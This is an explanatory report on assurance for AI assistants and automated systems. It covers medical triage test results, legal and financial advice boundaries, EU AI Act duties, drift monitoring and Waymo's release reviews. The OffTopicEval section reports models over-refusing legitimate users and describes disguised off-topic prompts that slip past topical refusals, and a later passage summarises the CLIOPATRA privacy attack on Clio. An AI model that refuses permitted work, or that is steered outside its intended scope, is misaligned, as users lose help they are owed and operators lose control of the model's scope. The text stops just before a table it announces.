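Adding medical information can make responses less safe. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses. After the researchers added normal laboratory results, it appeared in none. This is only one scenario, but it matters because the product's main new feature is access to people's records. A company that tests its crisis safeguards without records attached could miss the problem.

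Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the reported triage failure rate depends heavily on the test's format. The original prompt required the model to answer with a single letter and barred it from asking questions, whereas a real user would get a paragraph and could reply. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested other models.

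In their first experiment, which used an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option when it had to pick a letter, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could answer freely. On the original study's four emergency descriptions, free-text answers did worse instead. Six models were not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the exact original prompt and in 50% of free-text answers to patient-style versions. All the free-text errors were advice to get care the same day, which the graders scored as C because the scale has no option between C and D.

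These results are a good reason not to quote 52% as a general failure rate, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT Health would have handled the asthma cases better in ordinary conversation. Real users may also do worse than either format suggests, because people in the Oxford trial often left out important symptoms.

Newer models seem to do better on related tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses on high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 8 of 50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. With 50 responses, ChatGPT's true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%.

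*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that a company won't catch the remaining errors by checking how confident the model is. The 15 chatbots underestimated the urgency of psychiatric emergencies 23 times, and gave a high confidence rating each time.

### Legal information and legal practice

Countries differ in how much legal work they reserve for lawyers. In England anyone can give general legal advice, and the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting a court case for someone else. US states are usually stricter. Their definitions vary, but a non-lawyer can generally explain the law but not apply it to a particular person's situation. An assistant that explains how eviction notices work is giving information, but one that reads a tenant's notice, tells her it is invalid and drafts her reply is doing what a lawyer would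 do.

A disclaimer can have more legal effect when an assistant gives legal advice than when it gives medical advice. Texas excludes software from its definition of legal practice if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. Such a disclaimer could therefore keep an assistant within the law in Texas, but a similar one might do little to change its status with the FDA, and neither would make its answers more accurate.

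A court in Chicago is now considering whether the provider itself can be practising law. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI there in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and that in doing so it practised law without a licence.

Regulators can also act on a company's advertising claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that DoNotPay had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that the FTC finalised in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and bars it from making such claims without evidence. With this approach, regulators don't need to decide where information ends and legal practice begins.

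The best-known failure is citing court cases that don't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods passed 1,000 entries in 2026. The database is evidence that the problem persists, but it can't be used to calculate how often it occurs, because it includes only errors that courts noticed and doesn't count filings without errors.

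In 2024, Stanford researchers found that specialised legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave a false answer, or cited a source that didn't support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, and current ones may do much better. Software can check whether a cited case exists before the user sees the citation. It is harder to check whether a real case supports the argument, particularly for a tenant who is using the assistant because she can't afford a lawyer.

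### When financial guidance becomes advice

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people in the business of advising others on securities for pay, but excludes ordinary financial publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to investment newsletters, largely because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. An assistant that explains index funds resembles a newsletter, but one that reads someone's account balances and then recommends selling a particular fund is much harder to describe as a publisher. The company selling the assistant could still argue that a general subscription isn't payment for investment advice.

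In the UK, a business needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to advise people on the merits of buying or selling particular investments, but not to give general information about how pensions work. Since April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", which falls between general information and full personal advice. It consists of suggestions designed for a group of people in similar circumstances. For example, a firm could tell customers who are withdrawing their pensions unusually fast that a lower rate might suit people like them.

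Someone who loses money after following a general chatbot's suggestion usually has no access to the UK's financial ombudsman or compensation scheme, because these mainly cover authorised firms.

Mistakes can also begin with the user. In 2025 the consumer group Which? asked several assistants how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The actual allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the error, and a saver who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

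In all three fields, an assistant's answers get closer to regulated advice as it has more information about the user. That information also makes the answers more useful, so a company that wants a better product will keep moving towards the legal boundary.

### Changing the purpose under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, usually the company that developed it. Under Article 25, another business can become the provider by changing the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

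Suppose a bank buys a general assistant to summarise documents and later sets it up to score loan applicants. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to manage the risks, write the technical documentation, arrange human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment. The assistant's original provider has to cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a disclaimer can therefore leave the bank with all these duties but less of the evidence it needs to meet them.

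These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, including medical devices that require an outside assessment.

The rule doesn't cover much of the everyday advice in this section. A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain is using it privately and doesn't become a provider. The list includes emergency triage of patients and AI that helps judges interpret the law, but not an assistant that tells a tenant about her rights or a saver which fund to buy. A company can also change its own product's purpose through marketing. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT in Europe for emergency triage, an old disclaimer wouldn't keep the product off the list.

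### Bad answers and refusals can both do harm

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs (eWeek, *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*). England's chief medical officer warned that family doctors increasingly have to begin appointments by "undoing" incorrect information from AI (Pulse, *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*).

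OpenAI's main argument for ChatGPT Health is that it improves access to care. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a 'Dedicated Space' for Medical Questions* cites an OpenAI executive who said it was meant to help with problems in getting care. The argument is serious because many people who ask a chatbot wouldn't otherwise see a professional. In Britain, for example, only about 9% of adults receive regulated financial advice in a given year.

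A simple model shows what the balance depends on. Suppose that everyone in a group needs emergency care and follows the assistant's advice. Let $h$ be the share who would have gone to hospital anyway, and $s$ the share whom the assistant tells to go. The assistant helps those who would have stayed at home and now go, and harms those who would have gone and now stay at home:

$$(1-h)\,s - h\,(1-s) = s - h$$

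If $s$ is greater than $h$, more people go to hospital with the assistant than would have gone without it. With $s$ = 80%, the assistant would help where only half of these people would have gone anyway, and do harm where 90% would have. The same answers could therefore be good for people without insurance and bad for people with a doctor nearby.

The model leaves out a lot, including that people don't always follow advice and that one person's recovery doesn't compensate another who stays at home and dies. It also ignores the downsides of sending healthy people to hospital, which matter because an assistant could reach $s$ = 100% by sending everyone. But it shows why a company can't decide whether to allow the use from a failure rate alone. The company also needs to know what its users would do without the product, which few safety tests measure.

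Refusing every medical question would be a poor solution because it would prevent the assistant from explaining test results and helping users prepare for appointments, which are useful and relatively safe tasks. Refusals can be narrower, and refusing to calculate a child's dose does less harm if the assistant also gives the number of a pharmacist or a poison helpline. For legal and financial questions, it might refer users to a free legal clinic or a government pension service.

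### What to do when a disclaimed use is common

Once a company knows that many people use its product in a way it has disclaimed, it can't assume in its safety argument that they don't. The number of people matters more than their share of all use. If only 1 in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users described an emergency, that would be 300,000 people a week. If 8% of them got advice that wasn't urgent enough, that would be 24,000 people. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has published the real ones for ChatGPT's users.

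The company should first divide the use into tasks, because "health questions" is too broad to test or to block. It can then decide what to do about each one:

| Task | Reasonable treatment | Evidence the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a test result | Allow | Accuracy, and what users understand afterwards |
| Judging how urgent symptoms are | Allow with a bias towards caution | A trial with ordinary people in the real product, with and without connected records |
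| Calculating a dose for a particular person | Block, or seek approval as a device | A test that the block works, or a clinical evaluation |
| Finding the deadline to answer an eviction notice | Allow, with a link to the court's own page | Accuracy for each state the company supports |
| Recommending a particular investment | Block unless the company is authorised | A test with questions that include account details |

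A company can leave a blocked task out of its safety claim only if the block works. If the company allows the task, it needs evidence that the assistant performs it safely, even if its terms disclaim that use.

A disclaimer should count as a safeguard only to the extent that it changes what people do. The company could easily test this in a trial by showing the disclaimer to a random half of the participants and recording how many in each half check the answer or contact a professional. If 40% do so with the disclaimer and 38% without it, the company should give it almost no credit as a safeguard, even if its lawyers have good reasons to keep it.

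## Detecting use outside the assessed conditions

A company that excludes some users or blocks some tasks also needs to detect when people get around those restrictions. It can check each request against the conditions its evidence covers and respond before the model answers. It can also check whether the mix of use over thousands of requests still resembles the mix it tested. It needs both checks because a pharmacy's customers can double the share of questions about medicines without anyone making an excluded request.

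### A familiar request can be outside the domain

An input is unfamiliar if it differs from the data the developer used to build and test the system. It is outside the domain if it breaks a stated condition. Either can happen without the other. For an assistant meant for adults who write in English or Spanish, the combinations might look like this:

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
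| Familiar | An adult asks how to add fractions | A nine-year-old asks how to add fractions |
| Unfamiliar | An adult asks about a tax form that came out last week | Someone asks about that form in Finnish |

A detector that looks for unusual text would flag a new tax form but miss a child user. The child's message may be identical to an adult's, in which case nobody could tell from the message alone that a child wrote it.

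In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues call an input a "novelty" if it is inside the domain as written but would be outside it if the developer had listed one more parameter. The name is slightly misleading, since such inputs can look normal. If the assistant's written domain mentioned language but not age, children's questions would be novelties. Even a more sensitive detector wouldn't find them until the company added age to the domain and found a way to measure it.

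Errors in the data can also make an unsuitable input look acceptable. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of an altitude of 20,000 feet that becomes 2,000 feet through a data-handling error. A similar problem occurs when a child uses a parent's account, because the age on record is the parent's.

Sometimes the written domain itself needs correcting. In another of their examples, the specification for take-off stops at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft or they forgot a requirement. A company that gets many alerts about the same reasonable use should consider whether it also forgot a requirement.

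### Measuring distance from reference data

One way to find unfamiliar inputs is to measure how far they are from data the developer already has. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* uses this idea to derive a whole domain from recordings. It places a bell-shaped function around each recorded state, with a value $\alpha_i(x)$ that is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 further away. The combined score for a new state $x$ is

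$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

If two nearby recordings contribute 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest contribute nothing, the score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. A state counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of rejecting states like the recorded ones, and checks that rate on held-out recordings. Because the score falls gradually, the system can also warn before it leaves the domain.

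The researchers tested this method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose true domains they knew. With a 10% limit on wrongly rejected states, more than 99% of the states the method accepted were inside the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. Rejections exceeded the limit because it applies only to states like those in the recordings, which had missed large parts of both domains.

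A chatbot developer could apply the same idea to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The detector would probably have the same weakness, flagging much legitimate customer use if the developer's test conversations covered only a small part of it.

The method also identifies conditions with plentiful data, but the system isn't necessarily safe in those conditions. If thousands of children are already using the assistant when the company collects its reference data, their questions will become part of the derived domain.

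The developer needs to know which conditions its tests have covered. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divide each parameter into small ranges and check every combination of ranges. This gave about 55 million combinations for a vertical collision-avoidance system. They cut this to 192,000 by holding two variables fixed, and then to 76,416 by removing situations in which the aircraft were moving apart or had too little time left to collide.

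Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. The low figure isn't surprising, since the simulations weren't designed to cover the whole domain, but it shows how little a large dataset can cover. The more useful result is a list of the combinations that still need tests.

A chatbot company could use such a list while the product is running. A request in an untested combination is outside the assessed conditions even if each condition is acceptable separately, like the photo of a Spanish prescription described earlier. However, the method covers only parameters with a natural order, such as speed, so the company would have to list combinations of unordered ones, such as language and topic, separately. Ten languages, 20 topics, four types of input and three ranges of length make 2,400 combinations. Stefani and colleagues also stress that one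 test is enough to count a combination as covered, even if the system behaved incorrectly.

### Checking the stated conditions directly

Checking a limit the company has written down is usually better than looking for unusual inputs, because software can count photos and words exactly and can show the user the reason for a rejection. But each rule needs a way to measure its condition.

Building a separate detector for every condition takes a lot of work. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general models that read images could detect these conditions instead. They collected ten photographs for each of 232 road conditions, including signs, markings and types of weather, and asked four models to name what each photograph showed. The models did best with prompts that split the task among five specialist roles, gave definitions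 and required reasoning before an answer.

Ünal and colleagues gave each photograph a single label, so this part of the study measured how often a model found the main condition but not how often it reported conditions that were absent. A car that relied on such a model might recognise most snowstorms but also stop on many clear days because the model wrongly reported snow.

A chatbot company can use a second model in the same way, by asking it whether a conversation contains advice about a particular person's treatment. This avoids training a new classifier for each rule, but the company still needs to measure both kinds of error on conversations that people have labelled.

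### How much out-of-scope use a safety claim can tolerate

A system can give the same answer inside and outside its domain. Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, describe a traffic-sign reader that reports a 50 speed limit in three different situations. Their "uncertainty wrapper", a layer of software around the reader, uses location and rainfall to put an upper limit on the chance that the answer is wrong. The limit should hold with a chosen statistical confidence, such as 99.99%:

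| Situation | Upper limit on the chance of error |
|---|---|
| Mannheim, dry | 0.2% |
| Mannheim, raining | 1.7% |
| New York, dry | 100% |

The reader may be right in New York, but New York is outside its intended scope, so its test results don't support any lower figure. For a chatbot, an age check or a record of which product sent the request might serve the same purpose as the location signal.

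Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, separate three sources of error that an uncertainty wrapper should consider: the model's general limitations, poor input quality, and use outside the intended scope. They applied the wrapper to software that classifies blood cells, but didn't build the part that checks scope because all their samples came from suitable donors. They suggest that a scope check could use information such as a patient's age, but the study provides evidence only for the wrapper's other parts.

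Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, include scope compliance in the safety argument itself. Let $p_{test}$ be the upper bound on the failure rate from tests inside the scope, and $p_{oos}$ the probability that a use is out of scope. Since nobody can test everything outside the scope, they assume the system always fails there:

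$$p_{fail} \leq p_{test}\,(1-p_{oos}) + p_{oos}$$

Their example is a system that detects stop signs on public streets in Germany and may miss at most 0.2% of them. If it never leaves its scope, a test with 100,000 images supports this claim at 99.99% confidence as long as the system misses fewer than 149 signs. But a car may cross into France, or Germany may change the design of its signs. If this puts 0.05% of uses outside the scope, the tests have to show a failure rate of

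$$\frac{0.002-0.0005}{1-0.0005} \approx 0.0015$$

By the same kind of calculation, the system could then miss only about 105 signs.

If $p_{oos}$ exceeds the permitted failure rate, no in-scope test result can support the claim. Suppose 1% of an assistant's conversations are out of scope and its permitted failure rate is 0.2%. Even a perfect test record wouldn't show that the assistant meets the target. The company would have to detect and safely handle more than 80% of the out-of-scope conversations, reduce their number, or extend its tests to cover them.

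Assuming certain failure is a reasonable starting point when the company has no evidence, though it is very pessimistic for a chatbot, which will probably explain fractions to a child perfectly well. The weaker part of the calculation is $p_{oos}$, because Kläs and colleagues say that estimating it usually requires expert judgement as well as statistics. In their example it rises over time as roads and signs gradually change, so a company that estimated it only once, before launch, would miss the increase.

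### Models that decide for themselves what is off-topic

Many companies simply tell the model what its job is and rely on it to turn down everything else. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a bank's helper and a medical scheduler, and gave each of these roles to a range of models. Each assistant then faced three kinds of question:

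- **In-domain questions**, 50 for each assistant, which it should answer.
- **Plain off-topic questions**, 3,351 factual exam questions that it should refuse.
- **Disguised off-topic questions**, the same exam questions after another model had rewritten them to resemble the assistant's normal work.

These are the English results for some of the models:

| Model | In-domain questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
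|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

A company needs to see all three columns. Mistral refused nearly every plain off-topic question, but it also refused more than a quarter of the users it was supposed to help. Qwen-3 performed very well except when off-topic questions were disguised.

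Refusals also varied by language. Qwen-3 refused 40% of the disguised questions in Chinese and 62% in Hindi, while accepting nearly all legitimate ones. Mistral refused 97% of the disguised questions in Hindi, but it accepted only 49% of the legitimate ones, so it may have been refusing more questions of both kinds.

As an HR assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised off-topic question. A company that tests only the first message of a conversation would miss this drop.

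A reminder after each user message to go back to the original instructions often helped. It raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also refused far more disguised questions with the reminder, but its acceptance of legitimate questions dropped from 97% to 57%. The company therefore has to test the reminder on its own model.

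These models are at least a year old, and current ones may do much better. The exam questions were also harmless, and plainly off-topic in their original form. Real boundaries, such as the one between general facts about a drug and advice for a patient, can be much less clear. The model can base a refusal only on its input, so this method has the same problem with the nine-year-old as any other text analysis.

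The number of refusals is also a poor measure of out-of-scope use. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are plainly off-topic. At GPT-5's rates, the model would refuse about 197 of them, along with 93 legitimate requests, so about a third of the refusals would be mistakes. The count would also omit every off-topic request the model answered.

### Monitoring the whole stream

Checks on single requests can't show whether the operational profile has drifted. For that, the company has to count:

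1. **Choose the attributes.** These should be conditions in the safety claim, or features that affect the failure rate, such as language, topic and conversation length.
2. **Fix a baseline.** This should be the mix that supports the safety claim. If the company compares each month with the one before, a group can grow from 5% to 8% over a year without any month looking unusual.
3. **Take a random sample.** It should include weekends and evenings, when different people may use the product.
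4. **Test for a difference** between the sample and the baseline.
5. **Set a threshold** for an alert.
6. **Respond**, according to a plan that names who decides.

Suppose a sensitive group made up 5% of the assessed mix, and the company checks 1,000 conversations a day. Even if nothing changes, the daily share will vary by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.69\%$$

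An alert set three standard errors above the baseline triggers when the observed share exceeds about 7.1%. If the group's true share rises to 8%, the alert has about an 86% chance of triggering on any given day.

This assumes the company knows who belongs to the group. Suppose instead that it uses a classifier that catches 70% of the group and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The flagged share is then

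$$0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 5.4\%$$

before the change and

$$0.08 \times 0.70 + 0.92 \times 0.02 = 7.4\%$$

afterwards. The three-point rise has become a two-point rise, and the threshold, recalculated for the new baseline, is about 7.5%. The chance of an alert on a given day falls to about 45%.

If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct its estimate of the group's share. For an observed share $f$, the corrected estimate is $(f-0.02)/(0.70-0.02)$, which turns 7.4% back into about 8%. This removes the bias, but it magnifies random variation by the same factor as real changes in the share, so it doesn't make the alert more likely. The estimate will also be wrong if the classifier performs differently on the group's new members.

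Monitoring over several days helps more. If the rise lasts and the days are independent, even the weak classifier will trigger at least one alert within five days about 95% of the time. Smaller changes are harder to detect, and after a rise to 6%, even a perfect classifier would trigger the daily alert on only about 8% of days.

A sequential test adds up evidence from day to day. One common version keeps a running total:

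$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 55)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of conversations from the group in that day's 1,000. At the baseline of 50, the total tends to fall back to zero, while at 60 it grows by about five a day. If the company sets the alarm at 28, it would detect a lasting rise to 6% after about six days on average, compared with about 12 for the daily test. It would also have fewer false alarms than with the daily test.

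The company will monitor more than one group, so false alarms will add up. For each group, the daily test would go off by chance on roughly one day in 400. With 50 groups, this means more than three false alarms a month, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

Some attributes, such as conversation length, have a distribution rather than a single share. Two-sample tests compare the live distribution with the reference one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, measures the largest gap between their cumulative shares. If 90% of the tested conversations had fewer than 50 messages but only 70% of live ones do, the gap is at least 0.2. SafeML is a family of methods that use such distances to monitor classifiers while they run. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes SafeML as involving a person when conditions change. The original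 version left open how large a distance should count as a problem, and *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes an attempt to set that threshold systematically.

### Choosing a threshold that means something

In a very large sample, almost any difference is statistically significant. With a million conversations a day, a rise from 5% to 5.1% would nearly always exceed three standard errors but would hardly affect safety.

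Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, met this problem with their 1.97 million rows of data. They ran a standard chi-squared test on a variable that they knew was spread almost evenly, and the test still firmly rejected an even spread. They therefore recommend measures of how large a difference is, such as Cramér's V, which for this kind of comparison is

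$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2/n}$$

For the same variable, $V$ was 0.0013. They suggest treating anything below 0.1 as excellent and values from 0.1 to 0.2 as good.

These general ratings can be too lenient for a small but sensitive group. If the group's share rises from 5% to 8%, $V \approx 0.14$, which counts as good. The same change counts as excellent under the other recommended measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the group's share has grown by 60%, and if nearly all the failures occur in that group, the overall failure rate could grow by almost as much. Stefani and colleagues do allow stricter limits on parameters that matter more for safety.

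A better threshold comes from the safety claim itself. In the earlier pharmacy example, the assistant failed once in 500 conversations about medicines and once in 10,000 others. Suppose the company claims an overall failure rate below 0.03%. With a share $w$ of conversations about medicines, the claim holds as long as

$$0.002\,w + 0.0001\,(1-w) < 0.0003$$

which means that $w$ must stay below about 10.5%. A rise from 5% to 8% would raise the failure rate from 0.0195% to 0.0252%, and the claim would still be true. The alert at 7.1% then gives the company time to act before the claim fails. Before relying on this, the company should test some of the new conversations, in case the new users ask harder questions than the old ones.

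### Summaries of use that protect privacy

A company can count only the groups it has thought of. To find others, someone has to look at how people use the system, but chatbot conversations are often private.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters, and another model writes a title and description for each cluster. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see the remaining descriptions without having to read the conversations.

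Clustering conversations is useful because an analyst can discover uses that nobody expected. Anthropic used Clio to watch for unexpected uses when it launched new features, and found a network of accounts producing search engine spam that was hard to recognise in any single conversation. Clio is also cheap to run, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

In a test with almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. A 6% error rate matters little for a topic that makes up 10% of use, but it could distort the apparent size of one that makes up 0.5%.

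Rare uses remain difficult to track. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, using Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.002% broke the company's election rules. In a sample of 250,000, 0.002% would be only five conversations. If the average were five per weekly sample, ten or more would turn up by chance in about 3% of weeks, so even an apparent doubling would be weak evidence of a change.

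The minimum cluster size makes this worse. It protects individuals, but it can also hide a small group of users at serious risk. A company that cares about such a group should count it separately.

Clio's privacy protections aren't guaranteed to work either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an attacker could extract private medical details from a local copy of Clio despite its layers of protection. They used artificial patient conversations and didn't attack Anthropic's live system. They argue that only systems with formal privacy guarantees, such as Urania, would rule out this kind of leak.

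Usage data are easier to trust if outsiders can study them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data, shared aggregate results with the groups, and commissioned an extra privacy audit. Outside groups could use such a programme to check whether actual use matches a provider's stated intended use, although they would still depend on the provider to draw the sample.

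### Use that the company cannot see

A lack of alerts is reassuring only if the company can see most of the use. Suppose it can observe 40% of conversations, and 5% of those involve the sensitive group. The group's share of all conversations could then be anywhere from 2% to 62%, depending on how many of the unobserved conversations involve it. Several common arrangements limit what a company can see in this way.

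Some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps none of their data. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect if it can't monitor traffic. Its solution is the customer-controlled storage described earlier, with a phased rollout from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without data retention.

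The new system is meant to catch misuse, and ordinary drift isn't misuse. If a bank's staff start asking its assistant about their health, they haven't necessarily broken any rule, and an abuse filter may not flag the conversations. The provider or the bank could instead classify each conversation as it happens and keep only daily totals for each language and topic. These totals would reveal less about individuals and would be enough for the tests described above.

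Providers may also miss use that happens through other companies' products. The Clio study excluded business customers and everyone who used Anthropic's models through its developer interface. Even when a provider can read the text from such a product, it may not know that the product is, for example, a teddy bear. The provider could require integrators to report monthly totals for each group of users, but it would have to check some of these reports.

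When a model's weights are downloadable, the developer sees almost nothing of how people use it. The developer could look at public collections of conversations, but these differ a lot from one another. Tamkin and colleagues found that one popular collection had many requests for image-generation prompts, while another had more conversations testing the model's limits. Neither would be a safe baseline for a hospital that runs the model on its own computers.

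Finally, a company can't monitor an attribute that it doesn't record. For example, it usually can't tell from old logs whether nurses are using its assistant. It can ask a random sample of users, but those breaking the rules have a reason to lie. Surveys by outsiders can also help, as when they showed how many teenagers use chatbots without their parents' knowledge.

### Responding to an alert

The right response depends on what the company has detected and on how much harm a mistaken response would do:

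| What the company has detected | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A request that clearly breaks a condition | Refuse that part and suggest another source of help | A legitimate user doesn't get an answer |
| A request that may break a condition, with high stakes | Route it to a person | Staff time and a delay for the user |
| A feature that attracts a lot of out-of-domain use | Restrict the feature or turn it off | Everyone who used it properly loses it |
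| A mix of use that the tests no longer support | Withdraw the safety claim until new tests are complete | Unnecessary testing and possibly lost customers |

Refusal makes little sense as a response to drift. When questions about medicines rise from 5% to 8% of use, there is no particular conversation that the system should have refused.

Routing conversations to a person works only if enough people are available. With the imperfect classifier and a true share of 8%, the company would flag about 74 of its 1,000 daily conversations. Of these, 56 would belong to the group and 18 wouldn't. The classifier would miss another 24 that do belong. At ten minutes each, the flagged conversations would take about 12 hours of work a day. Routing is unsuitable for emergencies if users have to wait until the next morning.

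Restricting a feature is often the quickest way to reduce risk while the company investigates. For example, the company could turn off photo uploads for accounts without an age check. Waymo did something similar when it kept its cars away from roads likely to flood while it worked on a permanent fix.

When the company withdraws a claim, it stops saying that its evidence covers the new use. It should also tell customers whose own safety arguments depend on that claim, because they may need to add safeguards or stop using the product for some tasks. These steps don't protect anyone who keeps using the product in the same way, so if the possible harm is serious, the company should also restrict the use until it has test results.

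The company also needs to test whether an alert leads to a response. It could send its own out-of-domain requests through the product, or add enough artificial conversations to the monitoring data to cross the alert threshold, and then record how long someone takes to act.

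## Widening the permitted context in steps

Alerts sometimes show that people want something reasonable that the company hasn't assessed. If thousands of Portuguese speakers use an assistant that its developer tested only in English and Spanish, the developer may prefer to support them instead of turning them away. It can widen the permitted context one step at a time:

1. **Define the next step narrowly.** The developer can test "Portuguese text, on topics we already support", but "more languages" is too vague.
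2. **List the assumptions that the step changes.** The crisis filter now has to work in Portuguese, and the helpline numbers have to suit someone in Brazil.
3. **Set the evidence gate**, which is a test result or operating record that the developer requires before it widens the context. It should also write down which results would make it stop.
4. **Run with extra supervision.** A small share of Portuguese speakers get access, and staff read a sample of their conversations every day.
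5. **Widen, hold or withdraw**, depending on the results.

The developer also has to specify in its plan what happens if the results are unclear. At an evidence gate, it keeps the permitted context as it is until it has better evidence. If it has only set a delay, it widens the context when the time is up, whatever anyone has found. An outsider may find it hard to tell which one the developer is using until something goes wrong.

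### How Waymo approves a release

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company reviews its readiness before it makes safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces a new type of vehicle. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses. They fall roughly into three groups:

- **Engineering:** hazards across the whole system, cybersecurity, and whether the system passes the tests attached to its requirements.
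- **Driving:** avoiding collisions that other road users start, the predicted collision rate, stopping in bad places, obeying traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries.
- **Known problems:** judging each bug by its worst plausible outcome, tracking risks until someone resolves them, and monitoring the cars in service.

Some of these criteria measure performance. For example, Waymo compares its predicted collisions per million miles with a benchmark based on human drivers. Others check whether staff have completed a process, such as a safety analysis.

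Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders turns these reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board can attach conditions to its approval. It decides which new parts of the ODD to include (such as denser fog), how gradually to update the fleet, how many miles the cars may drive, and how to divide those miles between cities. The division matters because rain within the ODD's limits may be much more common in one city than another.

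The mileage cap seems especially useful, since it limits the harm from faults that nobody predicted. But an outsider can't tell how strict the review is. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, and no criterion formally takes priority over the others, so the board weighs them all together. Even the people who do the independent checks described in the paper work for Waymo. Still, the review has some effect, because single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past.

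### Waymo's first year of public freeway service

Waymo opened freeway trips to public riders in three metro areas in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Freeways have no traffic lights and few pedestrians, but cars drive faster there than on city streets and have fewer safe places to stop, and construction crews close lanes with only signs and cones.

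The table combines Waymo's reports to NHTSA with press accounts of the autumn incidents.

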